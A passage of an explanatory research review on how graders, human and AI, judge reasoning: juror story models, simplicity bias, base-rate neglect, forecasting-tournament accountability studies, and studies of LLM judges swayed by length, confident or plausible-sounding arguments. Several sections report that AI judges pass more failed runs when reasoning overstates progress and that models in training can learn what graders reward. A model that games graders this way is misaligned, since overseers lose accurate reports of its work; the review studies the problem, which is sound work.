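Changing the order of the evidence moved the conviction rate by as much as 47 percentage points. All four groups heard the same statements, so the evidence itself can't explain the difference. Nobody can say which of the four rates is best because, as *Jury Decision Making* notes, researchers can seldom know the right verdict in a trial, and story order may have helped some students understand evidence they would otherwise have missed. When both sides had the same order, the rates were close, at 59% and 63%. Story order had its large effect when only one side had it. A grader who compares a causal story with a count of cases is in much the same position as the students who heard only one side's evidence in story order.

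Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, list what makes jurors confident in a story. It should cover the evidence from credible witnesses, have no missing parts, not contradict itself and have no good rival. It should also be plausible, which jurors judge mainly by comparing it with similar events they know about. Jurors give too little weight to how reliable each source is and how strong each inference is. Graders' judgments of plausibility depend partly on the evaluator prior, since a story passes more easily if it matches what the grader has seen or heard before. Because a good rival story lowers confidence, a possible remedy is to show the grader a second story that fits the same facts. Hastie and Pennington studied mainly ordinary criminal cases, though, and a few of their mock jurors didn't reason this way.

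### Simple explanations, and what explaining does to memory

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured how much evidence it takes to overcome a preference for a simple explanation. The cases were about aliens on an invented planet, so that nobody would know anything about the diseases. In one case, an alien has two symptoms. One disease causes both, and two other diseases cause one each. In one version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens have the first disease, 225 have the second and 210 have the third. The chance of having the first is 50/750, or 6.7%. If the other two occur independently, the chance of having both is 225/750 × 210/750, or 8.4%, so the more complicated explanation is slightly more likely.

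Lombrozo gave 144 students one version each, with odds ranging from 15 to 1 in favour of the single disease to 10 to 1 against it, and asked for the most satisfying explanation. Overall, 71% chose the single disease, and over a third still chose it when the odds were 10 to 1 against. The students did use the base rates. Fewer chose the single disease as the odds against it rose, and the fall was about as steep as Bayes' rule implies. But they answered as if the simple explanation had started out about four times as likely as the complicated one (margin of error 2.3 to 6), so the complicated one had to be roughly four times as likely before half of them would choose it.

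About half the students justified their choice by saying that it was more probable, which suggests they weren't just picking the explanation they found more satisfying. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, because 69% of the students could do that kind of calculation when Lombrozo set it as a mathematics problem, and whether they got it right had little to do with which explanation they chose.

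Preferring simple explanations is often sensible. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2018) notes that they are generally more probable before any evidence comes in. The preference also varies with how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when one cause competed with two that worked together to produce a single effect, and it reversed with a third arrangement.

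People may choose whichever account best ties the facts together. That would explain why they prefer an extra detail about Linda but one fewer disease for Treda. Feminism connects Linda's present life with her past, and a single disease connects Treda's symptoms.

Explaining something can also change what people believe about how common its cause is. In a further experiment by Lombrozo, 108 students learned the base rates by watching screens that showed which of 75 aliens tested positive for each disease. They then explained Treda's symptoms, and afterward estimated how common each disease was. Those who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its disease was. This is worse than underweighting the base rate, because someone who checks the explanation against the remembered rate will find that the two agree.

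Tversky and Kahneman found a related effect with motives. They described an importer under police investigation and asked students to rank four possible findings. "Killed one of his employees" ranked higher when it continued "to prevent him from talking to the police", although the added motive excludes killings for any other reason. In their experience, adding a motive has this effect if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to readers unprompted. A fluent model can supply such motives and causes for almost any outcome.

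### Interviews with random answers

In 1979 a change in the law forced a Texas medical school to take 50 more students, and it chose them from applicants it had rejected largely because of their interviews. These students did as well as everyone else. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) uses this case to introduce an experiment on whether interviews merely fail to improve predictions or make them worse.

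Seventy-six students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's average grade up to then, and the experimenters told them that this was the best statistical predictor available. Sixty-eight of the interviewers also predicted the grade of a second student, whom they hadn't met, using only background information and past grades.

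Some interviewers could ask whatever they liked. The rest had to ask questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For 26 of these interviewers, the student secretly stopped answering truthfully after a halfway break and followed a rule instead. The answer was yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you study at home?" would get a yes and "Do you study at night?" would get a no, whatever the student's habits.

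Predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.31 when made after an interview and at 0.61 when made without one. Repeating the past average alone would have given a correlation of 0.65.

None of the interviewers found out about the random answers. Interviewers rated, on a four-point scale, whether the interview had given them valuable information for the prediction. Those who got random answers averaged 3.31, and those who got truthful answers to the same kind of question averaged 3.00. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that random interviews seemed more useful, but there is no sign that they seemed less useful. The random group's predictions weren't significantly less accurate.

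The first of two separate processes is what Dana and colleagues call sensemaking, in which people can build a coherent impression from almost any answers. In their example, a job candidate arrived 25 minutes late without knowing it. The candidate's composure impressed the panel, and no one asked a question that might have revealed the misunderstanding. Sensemaking explains the interviewers' confidence, and the evidence for it is the comparison between random and truthful answers.

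The second process, dilution, accounts for the loss of accuracy. When people have a lot of weak information, they rely less on the strong information. The evidence for this is the comparison between predictions made with and without an interview. Past grades describe the individual student, so they aren't strictly a base rate, but like a base rate, they are a dull number next to a vivid person. A rationale that states the right base rate and then adds a page of particulars could dilute it for a grader in the same way, though nobody in this experiment graded a rationale.

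The evidence for sensemaking is stronger than the evidence for dilution. The 0.65 comes from predictions of only seven semester grades, so it depends heavily on which students took part. In a second study, 64 people watched recorded interviews with eight other students, and this time the random interviews were random from start to finish. Viewers again rated them as useful as the truthful ones. Even after learning that half the recordings were random, they took 19 of the 32 random interviews for truthful ones. But dilution did not appear, since predictions correlated with grades at 0.28 after an interview and 0.26 without one. Watching an interview may do less harm than conducting one. It may also matter that past grades predicted poorly for these students (0.37), which left less good information to dilute.

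People don't expect dilution. Dana and colleagues described the methods to 169 other students and asked them to rank the types of interview by how much each would improve accuracy. The students knew that past grades would be available, but 57% ranked a completely random interview above no interview.

### When people do use base rates

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the research and concluded that psychologists had exaggerated base-rate neglect. People almost always use base rates to some degree, though how much depends on the task. Even in the original engineer problem, the five-point difference was small but statistically significant. A reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard.

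One weakness of the engineer problem is that the base rate matters only if the descriptions really are a random sample. Participants had only the experimenters' word for this, and in fact the experimenters had made up the descriptions, some of them to fit a stereotype. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated the experiment with 97 students. Half of them read that the sampling was random, as before. The others saw ten sheets of paper, three or seven of them marked E for engineer, watched the experimenter fold them and drop them into an urn, and drew one themselves. (The urn was a trick, since all ten sheets carried the same description.)

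Under Bayes' rule, answers from the groups with high and low base rates should have differed by about 28 percentage points. They differed by 9.8 points when students only read about the sampling and by 17.3 when they saw it. For Dick, the man with the uninformative description, the difference rose from 1.2 to 17.8 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues also tried a soccer problem with the same mathematical form, theorizing that people already think about matches this way. The answers to that problem were indistinguishable from those Bayes' rule gives.

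Giving people counts also helps, as it seemed to with Feufel and colleagues' medical students. Gigerenzer's *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* reports that untrained people who get counts reach the exact Bayesian answer about half the time. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of people gave a larger one. The share fell to 25% when the questions asked how many of 100 men, and to 11% when people also had to say first how many of the men were over 55. And in Lombrozo's last experiment, students gave up the simpler explanation when the information left no doubt that the complicated one was more probable.

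Sometimes the story should outweigh the base rate. If the base rate is 10%, a description with a likelihood ratio of 50 should raise the probability to about 85%. Koehler adds that people can safely ignore the base rate when the details of the case already contain the same information, and that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date. A grader who discounts a doubtful base rate in favour of specific, reliable evidence isn't making a mistake. But people treated Dick's description as evidence when it was not.

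People neglect base rates most when the rate is a percentage they have to take on trust and the description fits a stereotype or supplies a cause. The neglect is weak when they have watched the sample being drawn, know the subject from experience or can count the cases. Many graders of a model's rationale will be closer to the first situation, since they see a single case, a coherent account of it and perhaps a percentage mentioned in passing.

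## Does rewarding people for good reasoning make them more accurate?

Experiments on stories and base rates test what convinces people, but not how a writer's reasoning changes when the writer is rewarded for being convincing, as a model is in training. The closest human parallel is a forecasting tournament, in which people estimate the chance of a future event and write a rationale for the estimate. Graders can score the rationale at once, and the organisers can score the estimate when the outcome is known. The organisers can therefore reward some forecasters for their reasoning and others for their accuracy, and then see which group forecasts better.

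### Three ways to judge a forecaster

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, with 1,850 people in the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could change each estimate until the question closed.

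Everyone first took a 90-minute online course on ten forecasting guidelines. The first guideline was to find a comparison class and work out the base rate. Others were to look for statistical models, review past mistakes and know who holds power.

Chang and colleagues then randomly divided the forecasters into three groups. Forecasters in the first group were judged only on the accuracy of their forecasts (outcome accountability), those in the second only on the quality of their reasoning (process accountability), and those in the third on both equally (hybrid accountability).

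The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The forecasters knew roughly how this half worked, but not which habits counted. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for how useful it was and how well it applied the guidelines. Each rationale had about 11 raters on average, who didn't see the writer's name or probability estimate.

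The conditions of this test favored grading people on their reasoning. The graders had learned to look for base rates, and their standard came from a course that had improved accuracy in earlier years. They also couldn't reward a rationale just for reaching the number they had in mind.

### Who forecast best

To compare the groups, Chang and colleagues averaged each group's estimates every day and scored the average. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them to match the scale used earlier. The last column shows the probability someone would have to put on the right answer to every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

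| What counted | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 | 63% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.149 | 61% |
| Reasoning | 0.165 | 59% |
| Accuracy (separate platform) | 0.141 | 62% |
| Neither (separate platform) | 0.206 | 55% |

The group judged on reasoning forecast significantly worse than both the group judged on accuracy and the group judged on both.

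The people who were judged on neither accuracy nor reasoning did much worse than anyone else, but they also differed in other ways. They joined through a separate platform after reading about the tournament in the media, took no course and got no feedback. The lack of a course probably made little difference, because another group judged on accuracy scored 0.135 without taking it, but the lack of feedback could have mattered a good deal. So the experiment is strong evidence that rewarding accuracy works better than rewarding reasoning, but it only weakly supports the claim that rewarding reasoning works better than rewarding nothing.

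The gap was smaller between individuals than between group averages. A typical person judged on reasoning scored about 0.009 worse than one judged on accuracy, which is barely significant, and another measure of error showed no significant difference. A simple identity suggests why the averages differed more:

average individual score = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

If two groups have similar individual scores but one has a worse average forecast, the forecasts in that group must vary less. People judged on their reasoning may have thought more alike because they were all trying to show that they followed the same guidelines, or they may all have been more cautious. (The two analyses don't cover exactly the same forecasts, so this is a rough inference.)

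The gap also grew over the season. Individuals in the accuracy and reasoning groups did about equally well on early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. Everyone learned how the questions turned out, but the reasoning group wasn't scored on those outcomes and saw their own Brier scores only after the season. Chang and colleagues think that people learn things from outcomes that the guidelines leave out, and that they learn them faster when they are scored on accuracy. Dropouts may also have contributed, since about 20% of the reasoning group left, compared with about 15% of the accuracy group.

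### Simple tasks and complex ones

Before this experiment, most psychologists who had studied the question recommended judging people on process. They worried that pressure for results makes people anxious, keeps them committed to failing plans and discourages complex thinking. Their evidence came mainly from single laboratory sessions, on tasks where good methods fairly reliably lead to good results.

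De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, had already found a limit to that advice. People learned to use features such as colour and size to predict how popular different models of a phone would be. In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity. In the complex version, the effect of one feature depended on the others. People judged on process did better than those judged on outcomes, but only in the simple version.

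Their explanation is that people who expect to justify a judgement work out more carefully what each cue contributes. This helps when the right answer is a weighted sum of the cues. In terms of the lens model, it makes the judge more consistent. When the cues interact, people do better by remembering similar past cases, and having to explain themselves doesn't improve their memory.

Even the benefit in simple tasks may be small. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, repeated the simple phone task and found an effect in the same direction, but about half the size and with much weaker statistical support. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no effect at all. Their participants estimated how poisonous invented bugs were from the size of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on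 their backs. In the simple version, the answer was

toxicity = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄,

where each x is one of the features, scored from 0 to 5. In the complex version, some of the features multiplied each other. Some participants had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. This made them no more or less accurate in either version. Nor did the people who wrote more informative justifications judge much better (the correlations with accuracy were −0.03 and 0.16).

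These results don't quite contradict each other, because the studies made different comparisons. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who justified their judgements with people who didn't, and paid all of them for accuracy. Justifying judgements may not improve accuracy in simple tasks, and pressure for results may reduce it. Either way, a question about North Korean missiles is much closer to the complex tasks, because what a threat means depends on who makes it and when.

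### What accurate forecasters write

Rationales still contain information about accuracy. In a 2019 tournament, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile that summer. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored, which is narrative reasoning. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which is the start of a base rate.

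Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, tested which kind of writer forecasts better. (The figures here come from the preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*.) They trained a program on 200 rationales, half of which used a comparison class, to estimate the chance that a new rationale used one. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, so it was usable but imperfect.

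Among 485 people hired online for the 2019 tournament, those who used comparison classes more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation between rationale length and accuracy was 0.12. In data from the four years of the earlier tournament, which covered 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year), the correlation for comparison classes was 0.32, the highest of any feature tested and significantly higher than the correlation for length. Weighing opposing considerations in rationales also correlated with accuracy, at 0.20 in the 2019 tournament and 0.28 in the earlier one.

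A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the differences in accuracy between people. Some of that correlation may reflect who took part, since about an eighth of the forecaster-years came from "superforecasters", whom the organisers had picked for their accuracy and who wrote unusually long rationales. Comparison classes and rationale length are also hard to separate, because they correlated at more than 0.7 in the 2019 data.

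In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) tested how well a program could identify accurate forecasters from their writing alone, using rationales by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their best program could tell the 200 most accurate people from the 200 least accurate 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 65% when the groups were expanded to the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000.

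They then gave the program only the first rationale each person had written. Of the 100 people it ranked highest, 67 were in the better half. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast instead put 62 people from the better half in the top 100. That is a weak measure to beat, because one outcome is little evidence of anyone's skill, but the rationale is available before anyone knows the outcome.

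A grader could easily misjudge some of the features that distinguished good forecasters. Good forecasters wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. Their rationales were also harder to read, so a grader who prefers smooth prose would tend to mark them down.

The link between other features and accuracy changes from one setting to another. On Good Judgment Open, the better forecasters made more hedged statements. But Zong and colleagues found that financial analysts' notes on company earnings contained fewer hedges when the analyst's forecast was more accurate. A grader who had learned to reward hedging on the forecasting site would have favoured the analysts' less accurate forecasts.

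### What readers reward

Chang and colleagues also showed the rationales to forecasters outside the three groups, who could then change their own estimates. These readers did so 10.6% of the time when the writer was judged on reasoning, 9.9% when the writer was judged on both reasoning and accuracy, and 8.2% when the writer was judged only on accuracy. About 85% of the changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same for all three groups of writers.

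Writers rewarded for their reasoning forecast worse, but their rationales persuaded more readers, and the readers who changed their minds gained as much as before. The hybrid group kept most of this benefit with little loss of accuracy, so the hybrid approach is a sensible choice for an organisation whose members need to learn from one another.

The readers' ratings are less reassuring. Better forecasters tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.27. But the groups judged on reasoning were also rated higher than the accuracy group, and nearly all of this advantage disappeared after controlling for the length of their rationales and the number of guidelines they reported using.

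Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, looked more closely at ratings in the same forecasting project. They had 8,498 rationales that other forecasters had read and rated. For 4,317 of these, at least one reader had changed an estimate. A rationale's rating correlated at 0.45 with how often readers changed their estimates after reading it, but at 0.01 with whether those changes made them more accurate.

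That last figure probably understates how well readers judged the rationales. Many rationales had led to only one change, so the measure of benefit is noisy. And if most changes help anyway, the rationales differ little in benefit. Still, some difference was detectable. Schwartz and colleagues trained a program to predict benefit from the text and tested it on rationales that had each led to more than three changes. Its predictions correlated with benefit at 0.21. Length correlated with readers' ratings at 0.59 but with benefit at only 0.02.

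Quotations, numbers and parentheses also did more to raise readers' ratings of a rationale than to make it helpful. The rationales that helped had more words such as "though" and "whereas", which join one consideration to another. So a number in a rationale may be a sign of base-rate reasoning, but it may also be a date or a price that makes the writer look well informed.

### More display than accuracy

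If comparison classes and longer rationales are associated with accuracy, rewarding people for writing them seems natural. Karvetski and colleagues estimated how such rewards, the training course and working in a team each affected accuracy in the four-year tournament. They measured accuracy in standard units, where 1 is the typical spread between forecasters on a question.

| | Extra words per rationale | Extra accuracy |
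|---|---|---|
| Process accountability | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| Training | 15.9 | 0.09 |
| Working in a team | 8.5 | 0.18 |

Process accountability added the most words but improved accuracy the least. The 0.04 it added may be too high, because that figure pools all four years and the organisers judged people on reasoning only in the fourth. In that year, trained people working alone averaged 46 words and had an accuracy of 0.01 if nobody graded their reasoning, compared with 62 words and 0.00 for those judged on reasoning. In teams, the average length rose from 54 words to 73, while accuracy fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

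Some of the additional words were substantive. After allowing for length, process accountability raised the detector's score for comparison classes by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, as much as training did. In this respect, people judged on their reasoning wrote more like good forecasters, but they didn't forecast much better. They also wrote slightly more about the future, whereas better forecasters typically write less about it, as did people who were trained or worked in teams.

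A feature can go on predicting accuracy even when rewarding it achieves little. Suppose that

display = skill + effort to impress,

and that accuracy depends only on skill. If a reward raises everyone's effort to impress by the same amount, the best forecasters will still display the most, and the correlation between display and accuracy won't change. Everyone's display goes up, though, and nobody's accuracy does. A grader comparing two people under the same reward would still tend to pick the better one. But anyone who watched the grades rise and concluded that forecasting had improved would be wrong.

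Chang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In all three groups, people who reported using more of the guidelines were more accurate, and the relationship was about equally strong in each group. But at the same level of reported use, people judged on reasoning were about 0.1 standard units less accurate than people judged on accuracy. The formula doesn't explain why people judged on reasoning were worse rather than just no better. They may have spent time on their rationales instead of their forecasts.

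Features that are easy to fake are probably less informative even before anyone fakes them. In the fourth year, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Their ticks correlated at only 0.29 with what the detector found in their rationales. The detector's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.33, and the ticks at 0.15. Some people may have considered a comparison class without writing about it, but a grader would still have learned more from reading the rationale than from relying on the ticked box.

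Models may respond differently from people. The forecasters got a process score once a month, and for the first three months they got examples of good rationales with it instead of ratings of their own. A model in training gets a score for every response, so it has far more chances to learn what its graders like. But a model also writes its reasoning before its answer, while a person can settle on a number first and write the rationale afterwards. Rewarding a model for working out a base rate might therefore improve its answer too, provided the answer depends on the reasoning.

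## Do graders of model reasoning reward what sounds right?

One way to test what graders reward is to show them different reasoning about questions with known answers. If graders respond to how good the reasoning is, arguments for right answers should persuade them more than arguments for wrong ones.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o argue for and against answers to everyday questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer on the grounds that bedrooms are private and quiet, and against it on the grounds that many people share theirs. Neither argument gives new facts about the person in the question.

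The 100 questions came from two standard tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. Palta and colleagues used the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each of these three conditions, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Seventeen language models also rated every answer, with and without arguments, for another 13,600 ratings.

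The table shows how much the average rating changed when raters read an argument for the answer. The first figure in each cell is for social questions and the second is for general knowledge.

| Raters | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.47, +0.45 | −0.26, −0.44 |
| OpenAI models | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.26, +0.25 |
| Other models | +0.82, +0.92 | +0.42, +0.31 |

People still rated right answers higher than wrong ones, but the gap shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on general knowledge.

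People rated right answers lower when given arguments for them, which is hard to explain if people simply believe whatever someone argues for. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others not to say more than they need to, so an argument for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. The models rated right answers higher when given arguments, so they don't seem to react this way.

Another possible explanation is that people avoid the ends of the scale after reading any argument. Right answers started above 4 on average, and the higher an answer started, the more it tended to fall. According to the paper's regression, a right answer that started at 3 would have gained about 0.24, and a wrong one only 0.1 to 0.2. Much of the rise for wrong answers may therefore also be movement towards the middle. A control group that read something irrelevant would have helped to settle this.

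Comparing arguments for an answer with arguments against it is safer, because both sets of ratings come from the new experiment. People rated wrong answers 0.96 and 0.90 points higher after an argument in favour than after an argument against. For right answers, the differences were 1.12 and 0.63. So the arguments persuaded people about as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

Hastie and Pennington's work on jurors suggests showing people a rival account as a remedy, but this only partly helped. When people read both arguments, the gap between right and wrong answers was 1.46 points on general knowledge questions. On social questions it was 0.97, no better than when they read only the favourable argument.

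The "right" answer in these tests is the one most people find most plausible. The experiment therefore shows that arguments can shift people's common sense, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a truth that seems unlikely.

### Length, confidence and correctness

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) also found that people were more confident in a model's answer when the explanation was longer, even if the extra text didn't make the answer more accurate. People overestimated how often models were right when they read the models' usual explanations, but judged better when the wording reflected how confident the model actually was. Confident language is therefore useful to a grader if it matches the model's confidence, but a grader who sees only the text can't easily tell whether it does.

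Length made almost no difference in the experiment by Palta and colleagues. This may be because GPT-4o wrote all the arguments to similar instructions, so they probably didn't vary much in length.

Raters in a forecasting tournament tended to give longer rationales higher ratings, even though they had instructions to reward use of the forecasting guidelines. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared the ratings of 5,190 rationales with the accuracy of the forecasts. The average rating correlated at 0.62 with length but only at 0.07 with accuracy. Length was essentially unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

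Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between ratings and accuracy when they averaged over each forecaster's rationales, which removes much of the luck in single outcomes.

They also graded rationales with a formula. GPT-4o scored each rationale for sixty patterns, such as statistical reasoning and extreme confidence, and the formula, fitted to known outcomes, combined the scores, much as in Einhorn's study of pathologists. On the same rationales, the formula's grades correlated at 0.23 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.50 with the accuracy of forecasters.

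The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human raters, though, because only GPT-4o saw the probability each forecaster had given. The pattern with the largest positive weight in the formula was whether the rationale fitted the forecast, which nobody can judge without seeing the forecast. In a second set of forecasts, people's ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the formula did.

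Graders also see little statistical reasoning. In the larger set of 55,463 rationales, GPT-4o labeled 77% as containing causal reasoning and 19% as containing statistical reasoning. If developers collect preferences between rationales like these, many of the choices will be between two causal accounts, and developers will learn little from those choices about how graders treat base rates.

Graders seem to reward correct reasoning when they can check it. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied which of two model responses people preferred, mainly on mathematical and logical questions. They scored the responses on 12 qualities and trained a program to predict people's choices from the scores. The best predictors included correctness, completeness and plausibility, meaning whether a rationale "sounds right" regardless of whether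 it is true.

It's hard to separate plausibility from correctness in these results, because language models supplied most of the scores and may have marked plausible but wrong solutions as correct. The paper's three lead authors also scored a sample by hand. With their scores, plausibility was the second-best predictor in one dataset but not among the top five in the other.

### Can AI graders tell which steps matter?

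AI graders can read far more reasoning than people can, and developers increasingly rely on them. But arguments for wrong answers raised the ratings AI graders gave about twice as much as the ratings people gave. OpenAI's models may have favoured text by GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, but the other models' ratings rose nearly as much. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges also pass more failed runs when the reasoning overstates progress.

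Grading individual steps is harder for a judge than giving an overall verdict. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether AI judges can tell from the text which steps matter. To measure a step's importance independently of how it reads, they took small language models' solutions to mathematics problems, stopped after each step, and had the same model continue from there 50 times. They then calculated the share of continuations that reached the original answer. A step counted as important if that share rose sharply after it.

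In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in steps that read much alike. The first step, about the setup of the problem, changed nothing. The second, about the coordinates of one point, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed this chance by more than ten percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions were consequential. The researchers then asked four models to rate the importance of each step from the text alone. The best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum achievable given the random error in the measurements.

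Training models for this task helped, but mostly with wrong solutions. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps that the better trained models ranked highest were consequential, which is close to the achievable maximum. In right solutions, the figure was only 8% to 16%, against a maximum of 72%. Wrong solutions may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that contains the final answer.

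This result is a problem for using grades to credit the steps that made a solution work. A step can be correct and logically necessary but change nothing, because the model would have reached the solution anyway. A grader who rewards steps that look important will therefore often reward the wrong ones. The result doesn't show that AI judges are unable to spot mistakes.

All the models in this experiment were fairly small. The untrained judges improved with size, so a much stronger one might do better. But the trained judges hardly improved, which suggests that some of the information isn't in the text.

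### Do models neglect base rates?

An AI grader that neglects base rates itself may not recognise good reasoning about them. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave six leading models of the time a new variant of the engineer problem. In one version, a study had described 75 computer science professors and 25 humanities professors. In the other, the numbers were reversed. The models read the description of one man, Jason, and estimated the chance that he was a computer scientist. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have been nine times as high in the first version as in the second.

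When the description was uninformative, four of the six models answered almost exactly 75% and 25%, which is much better than people do on descriptions like this. But when Jason sounded like a computer scientist, GPT-4o answered 78% in the first version and 74% in the second, so the odds it gave were only 1.25 times as high in the first. For the other models, this factor was between 1.2 and 2.6. In the human experiments that Li and Rui used for comparison, it was about 2 when it should have been 5.4. So when there was a story, the models mostly used the base rate worse than people did.

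The models could do the calculation, though. In some cases they started working through Bayes' rule when the prompt told them to "compute" the probability rather than "indicate" it.

In a harder version, the prompt gave no base rates, so the models had to supply their own. The description of a student called Adam fitted agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest of three fields. When asked directly, GPT-4o estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students were in that field, but it used figures between 10% and 30% to calculate the probability that Adam was in it. Lombrozo's students similarly overestimated how common a disease was after using it in an explanation. A grader who checked only GPT-4o's arithmetic would miss its error, because the wrong number was an input to the calculation.

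The same models did better than people on textbook-style problems that gave every number they needed. Li and Rui suspect that models recognise such problems from training and follow the steps they have memorised. Famous problems are therefore poor tests. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that gives models the Linda problem almost word for word. A model could get it right by remembering the published answer. (The prompt's caption calls it a test of base-rate neglect, but it contains no base rate. It tests the conjunction fallacy.)

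Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used a much larger collection of judgement problems, covering base rates and other biases such as sunk costs. They gave three models each problem with and without a feature designed to cause a bias. On average, the feature shifted answers by 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Prompts meant to reduce bias made answers to these problems slightly less accurate. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, list base-rate neglect among the faults that recur in new generations of models, but their contribution is a theory of why this happens.

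The models in the two experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may not behave the same way. A model that reasons at length before it answers may well do the calculation without being told to. But that should help more when the prompt states the base rate than when the model has to supply it.

### When the truth is unexpected

The evidence on newer models addresses a related question, whether they can reach a true conclusion that most people wouldn't expect. For *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 published findings about the effects of policies and sorted them into obvious, ambiguous and counter-intuitive. One counter-intuitive finding was that parents collected their children late more often after a daycare centre started fining them for it.

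Four models answered questions about these findings 8,000 times in all. They were nearly always right on yes-or-no questions. In 26 harder cases, they had to say whether the policy had increased something, decreased it or made no difference. In those cases they were right 69% of the time on counter-intuitive findings and 68% on obvious ones, so the counter-intuitive findings were no harder on average.

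The difference appeared when the prompt asked the models to think step by step and list causes before answering. Compared with asking directly, this raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious findings but by only 14 on counter-intuitive ones. Judging from the paper's other figures, accuracy rose from roughly 70% to nearly 100% on obvious findings and from 70% to 84% on counter-intuitive ones. In He's proposed explanation, the reasoning starts from the expected answer and later steps only partly correct it. The instruction to list causes may also have contributed, if the most familiar causes usually point to the expected result.

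The errors were also consistent, since taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 72%. If a model grades the way it answers, training won't average out mistakes like these.

A confident claim also swayed the models. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on these cases fell from 70% to 42%. An AI grader that reads a confident rationale for a wrong answer is in a similar position.

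Only eight of the counter-intuitive findings were among the harder cases, and the three people who checked the sorting agreed only moderately. On those eight cases, GPT-4.1 was right 43% of the time, not far above the 33% it would get by guessing. The newer GPT-5.2, the strongest of the models, was right 94.5% of the time.

Memory could explain some of that success, because He chose findings that were prominent enough to be in the training data. Fame alone didn't help much, though. Accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a study, and the models got the very well-known daycare study right only 39% of the time. Still, a clean test of inference would need findings that were unpublished when the models were trained.

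### Marking down a base rate

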